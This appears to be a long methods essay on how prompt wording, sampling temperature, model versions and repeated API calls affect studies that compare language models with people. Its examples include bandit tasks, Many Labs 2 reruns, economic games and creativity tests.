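# Prompt wording, sampling and model updates in studies that compare chatbots with people

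## How chatbots are compared with people, and what can change the result

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. A chatbot is a language model that a company has trained further to hold a conversation. Since the early 2020s, psychologists, economists and survey researchers have given these models tests, questionnaires and moral dilemmas written for people and compared their answers with human ones.

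A chatbot's answers depend partly on the model and partly on the wording of the question, a setting that controls randomness and the date of the query. The last three sometimes affect the answers enough to change the conclusion about how the model differs from people.

### An example: the Horizon task

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022; usually cited as 2023, the year of the journal version) gave a series of psychology experiments to GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020. One was the Horizon task, published by Robert Wilson and colleagues in 2014. The player faces two slot machines, each with payouts that vary randomly around a fixed average. The experimenter dictates which machine to play for the first four rounds, and the player then chooses freely either once or six times. This number of free choices is called the horizon. A player with only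 one choice left does best to take the machine that looks better, but a player with six has a reason to try the less familiar machine early, because the information can improve later choices.

When the horizon is long, people pick the less familiar machine more often (directed exploration), and their choices become noisier (random exploration). Researchers can separate the two kinds of exploration by varying the four dictated rounds. In some games the player sees each machine twice, and in others the player sees one machine three times and the other once. Both effects are reliable in people, and *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) reproduced them in pooled data from 1,392 participants.

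Binz and Schulz described the task to the model in text. In one game, a casino owned two machines, F and J. F had paid 51 dollars in the one round it was played, J had paid 39, 40 and 26 dollars in three rounds, and six rounds remained. The model chose a machine by completing a line that began with "Machine". A program then added the choice and the payout to the text and sent it back for the next round. Binz and Schulz used one wording, the largest GPT-3 model and a temperature of 0, which makes the model return its most probable answer.

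Each player's score was regret, the amount lost by not choosing the better machine. GPT-3 had a mean regret of 2.72 against 3.24 for people, so it played better on average, but it did not play the way they did. Its first free choice was not significantly more likely to be the less familiar machine in long games than in short ones (p = .58), nor was it significantly noisier (p = .14). People also improved more than GPT-3 over the six free rounds.

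Elsewhere in the same paper, the two researchers gave GPT-3 a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over. It answered correctly when they listed the cards as A, K, 4 and 7, but wrongly when they listed them as 4, 7, A and K. They warned that the slot-machine result might also depend on how they presented the task.

Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, tested that possibility. They kept the task design and ran three OpenAI models (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo) at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Besides the original prompt, they tried a "chain-of-thought" version, in which the model writes out its reasoning before naming a machine, and a "quasi" version, in which the answer line is worded as if the model had reasoned step by step, but the model must name a machine immediately. For gpt-3.5-turbo,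 they added two versions with hints, one with the arithmetic for comparing average payouts and the other with an instruction to pick the machine the model had seen less often.

Wording mattered more than temperature. Chain-of-thought prompts lowered regret. The quasi version raised it above the level of the original prompt but brought gpt-3.5-turbo closest to the human curve. With altered wording, even text-davinci-002's regret fell over the six rounds, as it does in people. The arithmetic hint led to better play than people's, while the hint to explore led to play worse than random. In long games, a higher temperature raised regret at the start but made it fall more steeply afterwards.

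Loya and colleagues established that a model's score and learning curve on this task depend heavily on choices that Binz and Schulz had made only once. Their conclusion that the non-human behaviour in the earlier study "vanishes under simple variations of prompt" is too strong, because they did not repeat the earlier analysis. Binz and Schulz had tested whether the horizon changed the first free choice, whereas Loya and colleagues measured the slope of regret over six choices. Regret can fall simply because a player has seen more payouts, without any deliberate visit to the less familiar machine. Loya and colleagues also compared the prompts at whichever temperature had given each model the steepest slope, which favours finding a steep slope.

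The models in both studies are now several generations old, and later work has not produced a single answer. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran 35 models on seven experiments, again at temperature 0. Of the seven well-known models they discuss in detail, six scored above people on the Horizon task, and nearly all did not explore as people do. So the 2022 pattern was not unique to GPT-3, at least under that kind of prompt and setting.

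Other researchers trained models on human choices. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023), a model trained this way had a mean regret of 2.38 on the Horizon task, close to the 2.33 for people, while the version without this training had 7.21. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model, on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. Playing the Horizon task on its own, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and showed a similar level of directed exploration.

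Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, then ran the same model on the same task at temperature 1 and came to the opposite conclusion. They plotted how often it chose the better machine in each round and did not find the effect of the horizon or the improvement over time that people show. The two results are compatible, since a model can match people's average reward through a different pattern of choices. But someone who read only one of the papers would misjudge how settled the question is.

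Results from related slot-machine tasks also depend on the set-up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, switched on the "thinking" mode of several commercial models, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Exploration then came close to human levels in a simple game with two fixed machines, but not in a game with four machines whose payouts drifted. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper on a different task, found that extended reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions from evidence but only modestly better at gathering it. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the names of the options also affected how much models explored. With neutral letters and numbers, the models tended to explore about as much as a standard algorithm does. Meaningful names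 pulled them away from the rewards, and this effect was weaker but still present in large reasoning models.

### Three aims of a comparison

Researchers compare models with people for different reasons, and the reason determines which variations in the result are a problem.

Some researchers want to measure ability, so they use tasks with a right answer or a payoff and treat the human score as a benchmark. They may fairly search for the prompt that produces the best performance, provided that the prompt does not do part of the work. The arithmetic hint in the Horizon task did part of the work. People had to estimate the averages themselves, so the model that outscored them had help they did not get.

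Other researchers want to describe a model's attitudes: its moral judgements, political opinions or answers to a personality questionnaire. There is no correct answer here, so there is no best prompt. If a model approves of an action under one wording and disapproves under another that means the same, the data give no reason to treat either reply as the model's view. At most, a researcher can report how the answers are distributed across a range of reasonable wordings.

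A third group wants to use models in place of people, for instance to pilot a survey or predict the result of an experiment. They often use simulated respondents, which are models instructed to answer as a described person. A set of these is often called a silicon sample. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) treats this use as separate from studying a model as a theory of how the mind works, with its own standards of validation. A model that replaces participants has to reproduce the spread of human answers as well as the average, and it has to react to experimental conditions as people do. Regret below the human average is a good result on a test of ability, but it is a defect here because it would mislead anyone who used GPT-3 to forecast how people would play.

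In this third kind of work, accuracy in predicting a person's next choice is also weak evidence that a model can replace the person. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case. Suppose that one of two machines pays more often, and that the machines swap payout rates halfway through the game. People notice and switch after a few rounds. A crude model that just repeats the previous choice will predict almost every next choice correctly if it is given each person's real choices up to the last round, because people seldom switch. But when the model plays by itself, it stays with the first machine indefinitely.

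### How a model produces an answer

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. It can contain standing instructions from the provider, instructions from the researcher, a description of a person to imitate, worked examples, earlier turns of the conversation, the question, a list of permitted answers and a rule about format. It can also contain the opening words of the answer. For example, Binz and Schulz ended their prompt with "Machine" so that the next thing the model produced had to be its choice. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers caused by a change in wording, order or format that should not matter to the question, such as the new order of the four cards.

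The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for how well each token in its vocabulary would continue the text, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Sampling means picking each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield "yes" one time and "no" another.

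Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more random when raised and more repetitive when lowered. It changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divides by the sum so that the results again add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

Take a question that the model answers with a single token, with a probability of 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no". At T = 1 the formula changes nothing. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the two values become 0.36 and 0.16, and the share of "yes" is 0.36/0.52, or about 69%. At T = 1.5 the exponent is 2/3 and the share drops to about 57%. As T approaches 0, the more probable token takes everything, and the model answers "yes" every time. (Dividing by zero is impossible, so software treats a temperature of 0 as an instruction to take the most probable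 token.)

Suppose that 60% of people also say "yes". At T = 1 the model matches them exactly. At T = 0.5 its figure is 9 points too high. With a thousand answers on each side, that gap would be highly significant in a standard test, if a thousand answers from one model count as independent observations. At T = 0 the gap is 40 points. The model and the question are the same in all three cases. Changing the temperature can also create agreement. A model that says "yes" 69% of the time at T = 1 will match the human 60% at T = 2.

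A temperature of 0 also hides how likely each answer was. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both answer "yes", so a researcher who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart.

The direction of the effect is sometimes harder to predict, because one answer can correspond to several tokens. If the 60% for "yes" consists of 35% for "Yes" and 25% for "yes", while "No" keeps its 40%, then "No" becomes the most probable single token.

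| Temperature | Share of "yes" when it is one token (60%) | Share of "yes" when it is two tokens (35% + 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 57% | 62% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Both columns describe a model that answers "yes" six times in ten at T = 1. At T = 0, the model in one column always answers "yes" and the model in the other always answers "no". Temperature acts on every token, so its effect is more complicated in longer answers. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a small difference in an early sentence can lead to a different conclusion, and the formula no longer gives the final share of "yes" answers directly.

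Many systems offer a second control, top-p. The software keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their combined probability to reach p, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. With tokens at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and a top-p of 0.9, the 5% token is discarded and the 50% token rises to about 53%. In the one-token example above, a top-p of 0.5 would remove "no" and produce 100% "yes" at a temperature of 1. A report that gives the temperature but not top-p is therefore incomplete. Some recent models accept no temperature setting.

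These controls also affect how to interpret the Horizon results. When people explore randomly, their choices become noisier when the horizon is long. Binz and Schulz, and later Coda-Forno and colleagues, used a temperature of 0, which removes the random draw from each choice, so any remaining noise has to come from differences in the text between games. A lack of random exploration at this temperature is therefore arguably due in part to the setting itself.

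### Where the researcher reaches the model

Researchers can use a chatbot through a website or app, as most people do, or through an API, a programming interface that lets a program send prompts to the provider's model. The two routes can give different answers even when the provider uses the same model name for both. On a chat website, the provider usually adds its own standing instructions, may carry over material from earlier conversations, and chooses the temperature without showing it. Through an API, the researcher controls more of the prompt and often the sampling settings, and can send the same question thousands of times.

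Even through an API, researchers reach a model only by way of the serving layer, which consists of the provider's hardware, software, filters and default settings. A filter may block a question about violence before the model processes it, and a default may set top-p to a value that the researcher never sees. With an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers it acquired in training) anyone can download, researchers can run this layer themselves and record what is in it.

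The model's name also needs care, because it may not identify a single version. A snapshot is a model version with a fixed, usually dated, identifier. An alias is an undated name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot, so two researchers who use the same alias a few months apart may be testing different models. The name gpt-3.5-turbo, which appears in the study by Loya and colleagues, was an alias. They report using models available in June 2023, which narrows down the possible versions. A snapshot fixes the model version, but the provider may still change the filters or default settings around it. Version drift is any change over time in the behaviour obtained under the same model name, whatever the cause.

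*A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers who use a model that changes over time record its exact name and the date of the query, explain why they needed that model, and discuss how using it limits their conclusions. It also suggests, as an optional step, replicating the main findings on a stable model.

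### What it means for a result to replicate

Discussions of reliability in this field often fail to separate three questions, and a study can do well on one and badly on another.

To repeat a run exactly, researchers need the full prompt, the settings, the code and the same model behind the same serving layer. Setting the temperature to 0 helps but does not guarantee identical output from a hosted model. Servers may add numbers in a different order when they are busy, and a tiny rounding difference can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. Researchers who run downloaded weights on their own machines have a better chance of repeating a run exactly. If exact repetition is not possible, Abdurahman and colleagues recommend stating a strategy for dealing with randomness, such as combining many runs and reporting their mean and standard deviation.

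To test whether a finding holds under equivalent choices, a researcher deliberately changes something that ought not to matter and checks whether the conclusion stays the same. The hard part is deciding which choices are equivalent. Reversing the order of four cards is clearly equivalent because the puzzle stays the same, whereas supplying the average payouts removes part of the task. Adding the phrase "thinking step by step" falls somewhere between. It gives no information about the machines, but it may change how the model approaches the problem, and the people in the human experiment did not receive it. Loya and colleagues grouped all these kinds of change together as prompt variation, so their results show how controllable the models were more clearly than how fragile the original finding was.

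A result found with one model may not hold for others, and researchers cannot tell whether it does by keeping careful records or rewording the prompt a dozen times. Lin describes an experiment in which researchers told models to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and fill in a personality test. GPT-4 reproduced known differences between the two countries, but its predecessor, GPT-3.5, did not. A paper based on either model alone would have supported a general claim about "language models" that the other model's results contradicted.

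A study that uses one prompt, one model snapshot and a temperature of 0 will get nearly the same output on every run, but the researcher won't see how the answer would vary with a different prompt, snapshot or temperature. A study that samples many answers under many wordings may never produce the same transcript twice, yet its average can be stable enough for another team to confirm.

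## Psychology experiments rerun on a model: is each answer a participant?

Researchers who rerun a psychology experiment on a language model often collect about a thousand answers and analyse them with the tests they would use for a thousand people. Those tests assume that participants differ from one another and that each answer adds independent information. Answers from a single model can violate both assumptions.

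Much of the material for such reruns comes from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a project in which psychologists repeated 28 published findings with far more people. They gave each experiment to about half of 125 samples, which together contained 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) were statistically significant and in the original direction. The median Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications. Anyone testing a model can therefore compare its answers with a well-measured human result for each finding, including those that failed to replicate.

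Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran these experiments on text-davinci-003, commonly known as GPT-3.5. They left out 14 of the 28 studies, mostly for using pictures, comparing countries or relying on handwriting or fonts. For each of the other 14, they collected about 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, using a new API call for each answer. They preregistered their main analyses.

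Only eight of the 14 studies could be analysed. In three of the eight, the model's answers showed the effect that the original study had reported. Many Labs 2, which tested people, had reproduced four of the eight. The model's answers also agreed with Many Labs 2 in three studies, but not the same three. Only two studies gave the same result in the original sample, in Many Labs 2 and in the model. One was the "less-is-better" effect, in which people judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. The other was people's tendency to overestimate how many others would deal with a traffic ticket as they would.

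GPT-3.5 narrowly failed to replicate one Many Labs 2 finding, that people who read a passage calling them "consumers" trusted others slightly less to save water than people who read one calling them "individuals" (d = 0.12). GPT-3.5's effect was almost the same size (d = 0.11), but Park and colleagues counted it as a failure because the 95% confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.23, included zero. With four times as many calls and the same effect, the interval would have run from about 0.05 to 0.17, and the study would have counted as a success.

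### The correct answer effect

In the other six studies, nearly all runs gave the same answer to a question on which the analysis depended. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect when at least 99% of runs agree. In one study, all 1,040 runs chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50. In another, all 1,040 chose to travel to a distant shop for a discount, whether the item was cheap or expensive. On a scale of political views, GPT-3.5 picked the most conservative option in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and a moderate one in the other four. Other researchers have reported similarly little variation in simulated surveys and in models' creative answers.

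The planned tests then could not be run. The political study tests whether liberals and conservatives weigh moral concerns differently, but the simulated sample contained no liberals. In the study with the film star, half of the runs offered a choice between two certain prizes, and the other half offered a choice between a 1% chance of each. Every run chose the kiss. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, divides the difference by a measure of how much the answers vary, so here it would divide zero by zero.

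When the answers vary only slightly, the statistical test can be run, but its result can be misleading. GPT-3.5's answers gave a Cohen's d of 9.25 for the less-is-better effect, compared with 0.78 for people in Many Labs 2. If two groups' mean ratings differ by half a point, d is 0.5 when the standard deviation within the groups is 1, but 10 when it is 0.05. A very large d can therefore come from nearly uniform answers as easily as from a large difference in ratings.

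Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options for nine of the uniform answers to test whether the model treats these questions as settled, as the name "correct answer" suggests. For six of the nine, at least 90% of runs still gave the same answer, but the other three fell below that level. On the political scale, 99.3% of runs now picked the most liberal option, so the model had almost always chosen the last option in either order. In the runs where it picked a liberal option, the model still rated moral concerns more like human conservatives than like human liberals. In the version with a 1% chance, the share of runs choosing the kiss fell from 100% to 54%. The share giving a company chairman "a lot of praise" for a helpful side effect fell from 99.2% to 3.5%.

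Describing a different person in each prompt did not make the model's answers vary, at least on the one question where Park and colleagues tried it. They asked whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. The model answered no in all 982 runs, although it was instructed each time to answer as a person with a random combination of traits such as age, race, religion and education. In Many Labs 2, 17% of people answered yes.

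### Predicting which studies will replicate

Simulated samples might still help researchers choose which experiments to repeat with people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this "simulate-then-validate". Saynova, Hansson and colleagues tried it in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), using the same 14 studies. Nine of these had replicated in Many Labs 2 and five had not. They collected 1,000 answers per set-up from GPT-4o and three small open-weight models, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5.

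A simulated sample counted as predicting success if it showed a significant effect in the original direction. Precision is the share of those predictions that were right, and recall is the share of the replicable studies that the model identified. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and its best possible value is 1. The table gives the F1 scores, with the number of usable studies in brackets.

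| Model | Temperature 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 (11) | 0.67 (10) | 0.36 (10) | not run |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.22 (12) | 0.50 (12) | 0.67 (11) | 0.60 (10) |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.46 (13) | 0.50 (13) | 0.55 (11) | 0.80 (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 (13) | 0.67 (12) | 0.77 (11) | 0.80 (5) |

Saynova and colleagues think the best of these figures show that the method has potential, and they highlight Mistral's 0.77. But predicting success for every study, without using the models at all, scores 0.78, because recall is 1 and precision is 9/14.

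Precision is arguably more useful to someone who wants to avoid studies that will fail, and the models did better on this measure. Mistral's answers at a temperature of 1 supported six findings, five of which had replicated with people. But seven of the 11 usable studies had replicated, so a random choice of six would include at least five successes about one time in five. Several other settings had perfect precision, but for Llama at a temperature of 0.1 that was based on a single study. Fourteen studies are too few to tell whether the method works.

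At low temperatures, many simulated samples had no variation, and Saynova and colleagues counted those as predictions of failure, which lowers recall. Where the answers varied slightly, the effects became implausibly large. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, twelve effects had a magnitude above 4 and the largest was 21.6, while the largest human effect that Park and colleagues list for these studies is 2.5. At a temperature of 1.5, Qwen and Mistral produced so many unusable answers that only five studies remained for each.

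Temperature also reversed the direction of some effects. One study tests whether people think an unprepared student is more likely to be called on in class than a prepared one. GPT-4o's effect was 0.18 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.17 at 1, and both were significant. Llama's went from −0.21 to 0.17. Temperature moves the average answers as well as their spread, and it can move the averages by different amounts in the two groups. Saynova and colleagues had expected it to change only the spread. No temperature was best for all four models, and to choose one from these scores, a researcher would already need to know which studies replicate.

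### Comparing whole distributions

The tests so far mostly compare averages. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, compared the full spread of answers in the 11-20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The request indicates how many steps ahead a player is thinking. Typical human players ask for 17, which indicates three steps.

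Gao and colleagues chose this game partly because the models were unlikely to have memorised it. When asked for the rules of a famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning, the models gave them correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but they could almost never give the rules of this one.

One study ran eight models in 1,000 separate sessions each, at a temperature of 0.5, and compared their answers with those of the 108 people in the original experiment. It measured the difference using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. To test for significance, the researchers shuffled the labels "human" and "model" 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data diverged as much as the real data. All eight models differed significantly from people. GPT-4's request was 19 shekels in every session, while GPT-3.5's answers varied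 more than people's did.

Two further tests by Gao and colleagues show why comparing averages is not enough. GPT-3.5 with a Chinese prompt asked for 17.51 shekels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.70. A version of GPT-4o trained further on human answers asked for 17.42, with a standard deviation of 1.45. Although these figures are similar, the divergence from people's answers was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.015 for the further-trained GPT-4o. The latter was the only model in the study whose answers did not differ significantly from people's. But its training data reproduced the choices of the same 108 people, so the match gives no reason to think that it could predict answers nobody has collected yet.

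### Why 1,000 calls are not 1,000 people

With an English prompt, GPT-3.5's requests averaged 15.51 shekels over 1,000 sessions, with a standard deviation of 2.57. The standard error, which is the typical error in the average due to random sampling, was therefore 0.08 shekels. When Gao and colleagues translated the same rules into German, the average rose to 18.09, an increase of about 30 standard errors.

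The standard error is valid, but it covers only how much the average would vary if someone sent the same English text another 1,000 times. Those calls share one model, one wording and usually one date, so they don't vary as 1,000 people would in upbringing, mood and how they read a question. Requests from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, averaged 19.99 shekels in April 2024 and 19.03 in October, with a standard deviation below 0.2 in each month. Collecting more answers in April would not have helped anyone predict that change.

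Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares it to an experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but only one participant. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) draws a parallel with the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers test a few examples, such as particular sentences, and ignore that other examples might have given different results.

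A short formula gives the size of the problem. Suppose that a researcher picks K wordings at random from all the reasonable ones and sends each of them n times. Each answer is then the overall average, plus a shift that belongs to its wording, plus a chance element from sampling. The chance element is new on every call, so it averages out over all K × n calls. The shift is the same for every call with a given wording, so only more wordings can average it out:

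variance of the mean = wording variance / K + sampling variance / (K × n)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For example, a model might answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 (15 percentage points) across wordings. The wording variance is then 0.15², or 0.0225, and the sampling variance is about 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

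| Wordings (K) | Calls per wording (n) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.022 |

A researcher who used one wording and treated the calls as people would leave out the first term and report a standard error of 0.015, a tenth of the true figure. If 70% of people say "yes", the 10-point gap would then appear to be more than six standard errors, when it is less than one. The 1,000 calls give about as much information as 11 answers, each from a different, randomly chosen wording. Splitting the same 1,000 calls across 20 wordings, with 50 calls each, gives the equivalent of about 176 such answers.

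A researcher can estimate the standard error without knowing the two variances in advance. They calculate the "yes" rate for each of the 20 wordings, treat those 20 rates as the data and divide their standard deviation by √20. In the example, the rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.165, because they contain both kinds of variation, and the standard error is again 0.037.

The figure of 0.15 is an assumption, and real values differ widely. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which used a model to label data, a prompt with rearranged clauses gave results that differed by 8 to 28 percentage points from those of other prompts with the same meaning. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only about 3 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a more general version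 of the formula, with terms for the choice of questions, models and temperatures. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. In a safety test where models graded other models' responses, the choice of grader mattered far more than the wording. The usual standard errors were still 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety and political applications.

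If the standard deviation across wordings were 0.01 instead of 0.15, a single wording with 1,000 calls would have a true standard error of 0.018, so the reported 0.015 would be only slightly too low. A small pilot with several wordings can show how much the results vary between them. The wordings need to differ substantially, because 20 near-copies of one sentence would make the wording variance look smaller than it is.

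### When the calls do count as independent

A researcher can reasonably reply that the claim concerns only one model and one wording. If every call starts afresh with the same prompt and settings, and the model does not change, the answers are independent draws from the same distribution. The wording is then part of what the researcher set out to measure, so its term drops out of the formula and the standard error of 0.015 is right. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that such calls may be independent in this limited sense, but still objects to counting them as participants.

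The reply works only for narrow claims. Park and colleagues' data firmly support the claim that text-davinci-003, at a temperature of 1 and with the options running from liberal to conservative, nearly always picked the most conservative one. They do not support the broader claim that the model is conservative, because the pattern did not hold when the order was reversed.

The number of calls also matters less for the narrow claim. If the answer is a single token and the researcher can see the model's probabilities, there is no need to sample. A significance test against human data then shows only that the two percentages differ, not that the difference is large enough to matter.

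People in an experiment usually read a single wording too, so their average is also an uncertain answer to the general question. But a thousand people do provide some evidence about people in general. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is the set of models tested. Gao and colleagues had eight in their first comparison, and Saynova and colleagues had four.

Some researchers now account for repeated runs in their analysis. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) studied whether repetition changes how models rate statements, with ten simulation runs for each of 100 statements in the repeated condition. Its statistical model has separate terms for statements and for runs within a statement, so it does not treat every rating as a new participant.

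Claims about people need a further step, because a simulated average can be precise and still be far from the human one. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) take questions that people have already answered and find how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the confidence intervals become too narrow to contain the human average as often as they should. They use this to estimate how many human respondents a model is worth. On opinion questions from American surveys, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to simulate pupils' right and wrong answers, no model was worth more than about 20.

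## Creativity tests: temperature and the choice of which answers to score

A creativity test has no correct answers and a chatbot can take it many times, so the researcher has to decide whether to score one attempt, the average of many, the best of many or the variety of the whole set. Depending on that choice, the same outputs can make the chatbot look more creative than most people, less creative than the best people or less varied than people as a group.

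### The two tests

The two most common tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas in response to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, participants list unusual uses for an everyday object. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* gives the examples of using a book as a doorstop, a fly swatter or kindling. Judges then rate how original each use is, often from 1 to 5. To save time, many researchers now use a language model trained on earlier human ratings to score the answers, or a program that measures how far each use is from the object in meaning.

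In the Divergent Association Task, which Olson and colleagues published in 2021, participants name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Proper nouns and technical terms do not count. A program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. The cosine between two vectors is close to 1 for words with related meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In words, the formula in *CreativityNeuro* (2026) is:

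score = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of words

The standard version uses the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs. An average cosine of 0.22 gives a score of 78, which is typical for people. The human reference sample in *CreativityNeuro* has 9,297 people, with a mean of 78.26 and a standard deviation of 6.73.

### A human-level average

Haase and Hanel (2023) claimed in *Artificial muses* that chatbots had reached human-level creativity. They gave 100 Americans three minutes per object to list uses for a ball, a fork, a pair of trousers, a tyre and a toothbrush. They asked five chatbots "What can you do with" each object, followed by "What else?" up to three times. Six judges rated the originality of the ideas without knowing their source. Haase and Hanel then averaged the ratings for each person or chatbot on each object.

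These averages did not differ significantly between people and chatbots, but with only five chatbots, that is weak evidence that they are equal. The estimated gap was 0.21 points on the five-point scale with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are also consistent with a true gap of half a point, roughly the standard deviation among people.

Haase and Hanel also found that, on average, about 33 of the 100 people beat the best of the five chatbots. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, they added it to the comparison, using only the automatic ratings. Averaged over the five objects, 9.4 people beat it, though not always the same people, and the number ranged from nobody for the tyre to 29 for the ball.

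### Fourteen models, 100 runs each

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* For the word test, they ran each model 100 times with each of two prompts, using a new session every time, and converted the scores into percentiles of a sample of 8,907 people. The prompts were identical except that one said the words were "for the Divergent Association Task (DAT)". The table shows six of the models.

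| Model | Mean percentile, test named | Runs below the human midpoint | Mean percentile, test not named | Runs below the human midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 0 | 79 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 78 | 6 | 49 | 49 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 6 | 71 | 8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 49 | 45 | 47 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 67 | 37 | 79 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 23 | 84 | 33 | 70 |

A single run is weak evidence of how most of these models compare with people. One run of Mistral Nemo, for example, would have scored above the human midpoint only about half the time. The average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 2 percentile points, but it applies only to the prompt wording used. When the prompt left out the name of the test, Claude 3.5 fell from well above the human midpoint to just below it. On the uses test, a prompt that allowed silly or strange ideas produced an average percentile of 71,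 compared with 63 for a prompt that asked for practical ones.

Haase and colleagues left every model at its provider's default settings. Many people use the models this way, but defaults can differ, so some of the differences between models may be due to temperature.

They also report that GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies. In 2023, Cropley found an average percentile of 82.5 for GPT-4 over 102 runs of the word test, and Hubert and colleagues found an average score of 84.56 over 151 runs. The 2025 figures were 43 and 77.34. But those came from GPT-4o, a different model from the GPT-4 of 2023, and the earlier studies may have used other prompts and settings, so the comparison cannot show that any one model became less creative. On the uses test, the average rating was higher in 2025 than in 2023 (3.67 against 3.22), but the difference was not significant (p = .059).

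### Reaching the top tenth

On the uses test, all 14 models did better than the average person, with mean percentiles between 66 and 78. But only 3 of their 1,061 answers (0.28%) reached the top tenth of a human sample of 151. Haase and colleagues conclude that people are about 36 times as likely as the models to produce such ideas.

That conclusion depends on what counts as an answer. The researchers used 14 objects and requested up to 100 uses at a time, so counting each idea separately would give tens of thousands of answers. The total of 1,061 fits much better if each answer is a whole list. The preprint's table has 56 scores for each of nine models, which matches four lists for each of the 14 objects, and twice as many for each of the other five.

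An average over a long list rarely reaches an extreme value, because the strong and weak ideas cancel out. Suppose that ratings of single ideas have a standard deviation of 0.8 for both people and a model, and that the model's ideas are 0.25 points better on average. Each person lists five ideas and the model lists 100. If the ideas are independent, the standard deviation of list averages is 0.8/√5, or 0.36, for people and 0.8/√100, or 0.08, for the model. A typical list from the model scores higher than about 76% of people's lists, but only about 0.5% of the model's lists reach the top tenth of people's lists. The results of this invented example are close to the real ones, even though its model produces outstanding single ideas more often than people do. The 0.28% therefore doesn't show that outstanding ideas from models are rare.

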